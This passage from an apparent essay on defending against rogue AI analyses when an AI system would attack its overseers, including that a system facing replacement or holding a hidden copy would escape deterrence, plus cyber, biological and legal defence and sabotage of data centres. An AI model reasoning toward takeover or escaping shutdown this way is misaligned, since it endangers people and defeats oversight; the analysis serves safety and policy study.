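A system that could win might still not attack, because it may not know that it could. Suppose it values victory at 1, carrying on peacefully at 0.6 and a failed attack at 0.5. If it estimates its chance of winning at p, attacking is worth p + 0.5(1 − p), so it attacks when p is above 20%. If the others would shut it down after a failed attack, an outcome it values at 0, it attacks only when p is above 60%.

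Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. A system that would win only if it were the leader, and thinks it has an even chance of being the leader, would put its chance of winning at 50%. It would attack if failure had mild consequences, but not if failure meant shutdown. The others can therefore deter an attack they might not be able to stop, if enough of them would survive to punish the attacker.

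This is the best case for decentralized sanctions against a fast attacker, but the sanctions do not work on a system that has nothing to lose. If the system expected its developer to replace it next month and valued replacement at 0, it would attack for any chance of winning. The sanctions also do not work on a system that has a copy nobody can find, since that copy would escape the punishment.

### Attack and defence in computer security

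Computer security offers the most evidence about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Suppose a program contains 100 equally hard-to-find flaws, and an attacker needs only one that the defender has not fixed. If each side finds one flaw at random, the attacker gets in 99% of the time. If the defender finds and fixes 90 while the attacker finds ten, the attacker still gets in about 67% of the time. But if the defender fixes 99 and the attacker still finds ten, the attacker's chance falls to 10%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argue that the advantage can shift from attackers to defenders in this way as both sides invest more.

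AI makes it much cheaper to search for software flaws. In August 2025, DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, finished a contest in which automated systems searched large programs for planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the 70 flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Defenders can use such systems to find and repair flaws, but an attacker could use the same search to find flaws to exploit.

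Attackers were using AI too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, but only a few of the attacks succeeded, and it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. The models of 2026 are much more capable. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, to which about 100 experts contributed, describes growing use of AI in real cyberattacks, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

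In the Hugging Face intrusion, AI helped both sides. Together, these cases suggest that attackers have the advantage for now, mainly because finding a flaw is faster than getting everyone to install the repair. When the Blaster and Conficker worms appeared, Microsoft had already fixed the flaws they exploited. AI can write a repair in minutes, but a hospital may still take weeks to test and install it. Bengio also warns that current defences are designed for attacks by one carefully written program and may not cope with many different programs launched at once.

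In the longer run, defenders have some important advantages. A developer can search its code for flaws before releasing it, while an attacker has to wait until afterwards. The developer also usually understands the code better and needs to fix a flaw only once. If developers used AI to remove nearly all the flaws from important software, a new rogue system might find much less to attack. The dangerous periods would be before they finished and whenever a new model could find flaws that older ones had missed.

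### Why a biological attack may differ

Bengio considers biological weapons a prime example of a case where attack has a strong advantage over defence. An attacker could develop a disease in secret and release it all at once, and the disease would spread by itself while defenders looked for a cure. Human armies have rarely used such weapons, partly because the disease could infect their own side, but a computer program would not face that risk. According to Transformer, the 2026 report found that advances in AI's scientific abilities had increased the threat of new biological weapons.

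Defence against a disease is slow because a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected into each person, whereas a company can copy a software repair to a million computers in an hour. Suppose a disease has infected 100 people when doctors first notice it, and the number doubles every four days. It will have infected about 100,000 people after 40 days and about 100 million after 80. A 40-day delay in delivering a medicine could therefore mean a thousand times as many infections before it arrives.

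But an attacker also has to work in the physical world. An AI system that wanted to make a disease would need equipment, biological materials and people or robots to do the laboratory work. It would also have to get past gatekeepers such as companies that make DNA to order, which Bengio suggests should sell only to registered, trusted customers. So defenders may have more chances to stop a biological attack than a cyberattack before it starts, but far fewer once the disease is released. A group of AI systems that policed the internet well might never detect the preparations.

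### The law binds only one side

A defensive AI that obeys its owner also has to obey the law, or its owner may face prosecution. It can guard its owner's computers, refuse to deal with a suspect and warn others, but in most countries it cannot legally enter a stranger's computer to remove a rogue system unless the stranger agrees. Some police forces have wider powers, but those powers usually end at the border. A rogue system can ignore these legal limits and break into computers or pay people with stolen money.

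Whether defenders need permission to act could decide the outcome. Suppose a rogue system has 1,000 copies and adds 20% more each day. If defenders have to ask each computer's owner for permission and can remove only 10% of the copies a day, the total grows by 8% a day and reaches about 10,000 after a month. If they could act at once and remove 30% a day, about five copies would be left after a month.

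A defender that obeys the law also has advantages, because it can raise money openly, buy plenty of computing power and ask governments and internet providers for help. These advantages probably matter most in a long struggle and least in the first hours of an attack, when the time spent asking for permission is most valuable.

A system might also gain a dangerous amount of power without breaking any law. It could earn money honestly, buy companies and make itself hard to replace. Private defenders could still refuse to deal with it, but neither they nor the police would have legal grounds to shut it down. Under the definition used here, it would not count as rogue until it caused serious harm, and by then it might be too strong to stop.

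Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, much as Rodney Joffe wanted for people fighting Conficker. A licensed defender might be allowed to enter infected computers if it kept a public record and paid for any damage. But it could also enter innocent people's computers, and someone could use a false report to direct it against a competitor. LeCun's comparison with the police is apt, but it also reveals a difficulty with his proposal, because people normally accept police powers only when a public authority controls them.

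### When the attacker has the harder problem

After the IRA bombed a Brighton hotel in 1984 in an attempt to kill Margaret Thatcher, it said it needed to be lucky only once, while its opponents would have to be lucky always. People often say the same about computer security. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker that makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

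But an attacker also has to stay free long enough to make all those attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught, and otherwise the attacker can try again. It then succeeds before being caught only about 17% of the time. Noticing one attempt is enough for the defenders, so they do not have to stop every one.

An order with many independent powers and no ruler can be stable under these conditions. Most members would rather cooperate than attack, because an attack would probably fail and they would lose the benefits of cooperation. Larger attacks are also easier to notice and involve more participants who might expose them. This is a good general explanation of why people often keep the peace without a common ruler. It also gives defenders something to aim for besides stronger security.

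The rogue system's chance of success is 17% only if detection ends the attack. Hugging Face could expel its intruders but could not switch them off. If a rogue system had ten copies in different places and the defenders had to catch each one separately, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise to 84%. Identifying the attacker and gaining access to its computers may therefore matter as much as detection.

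Defenders can add layers of protection so that an attacker has to get past several. If three independent layers each miss 20% of attacks, together they miss only 0.8%. But the attacker will look for a route with fewer layers. If cyberattacks have to get past all three and biological attacks only one, overall protection against a system capable of both is closer to 80% than to 99%.

### Three drastic ways to stop a system that has spread

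If a rogue system had already copied itself around the world, ordinary exclusion might be too slow. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND found serious problems with three last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse, a worldwide internet shutdown and AI built to fight the rogue system.

A nuclear weapon exploding high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a very wide area. Covering the world's data centres would take many explosions, and some protected computers would probably keep working. The explosions would also damage the power grids, hospitals and water systems that people need to survive, and another nuclear state might mistake them for an attack. Using such weapons against a rogue system could make sense only if the alternative were almost certain to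 be worse.

Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage, but no single organisation can switch it off. Thousands of operators in different countries would have to agree, as the registries did against Conficker, and many would hesitate to cut off their own customers. A shutdown would stop copies of the rogue system from communicating, but it would not destroy them. It would also interrupt the defenders' communications and most of the world's business, so it might be hard to sustain long enough to clean every computer.

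The other option is closest to LeCun's proposal. Defenders could release AI programs that hunt down and delete copies of the rogue system, or simpler programs that spread through networks and use up the computing power it needs. This could work at the rogue system's speed, and a small group could launch it without waiting for the rest of the world.

That last advantage is also a danger. Welchia, the worm that hunted Blaster in 2003, overloaded the networks it was meant to protect, and a far more capable hunter could do far more damage. It would need to spread, hide and resist removal, the same abilities that make a rogue system dangerous. Russell's objection to armed protectors applies fully here. If several companies released their own hunters, the hunters might also attack each other.

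A hunter would be safer if its makers tested it, limited where it could run and gave it a reliable way to stop. Several parties would have to agree on who could release it and what evidence they needed first. All of this would have to happen before an emergency. If anyone could inspect the hunter, however, it would not stay secret for long. Of the three options, a hunter seems the most worth developing, but only as a backup to measures that keep a rogue system from spreading.

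### Deterrence by sabotage between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes acting earlier. A state about to build an AI system far more capable than any other would threaten its rivals, whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would have a reason to sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attack the data centre's power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would make a reckless bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

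Such sabotage is decentralized sanctioning by states. It largely avoids the problem of attacks outpacing defences, because it would come before anyone had a system capable of attacking. A large data centre is also a much easier target than a program that has already spread to thousands of computers. A state that expected a rival's system to threaten its survival would have a strong motive to act, although it might still hope that another state would act first, as Britain and France hoped in the 1930s.

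A threat of sabotage has to be very credible to work. Suppose a state would gain 100 by succeeding and lose 30 if its rivals sabotaged the project. It would give up only if it thought the chance of sabotage was above 77%. A state that could hide its work, or spread it over many small data centres, might think the chance was lower than that and go ahead.

Jason Ross Arnold criticises the proposal on this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). States can see a missile launch, but they may not be able to tell whether a rival's AI project is close to a breakthrough. They will act too late if they set the threshold for acting too high, and may attack a harmless project if they set it too low. If there are ten large projects and each has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 40%.

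The proposal also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate if a rival uses its weapons, which gives both sides a reason to leave each other alone. Here they threaten to attack a rival for developing a technology, so they have to keep deciding whether it is time to attack. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, and the victim might retaliate or move the work underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states reduce these risks by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities.

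Clear rules and inspections would make false alarms less likely, but they would require rival states to agree on what counts as a dangerous project. Without that agreement, the arrangement gives each state the power to judge and punish its competitors. It would also do little about a rogue system that came from a small project nobody was watching, or one that left the data centre before its rivals attacked.
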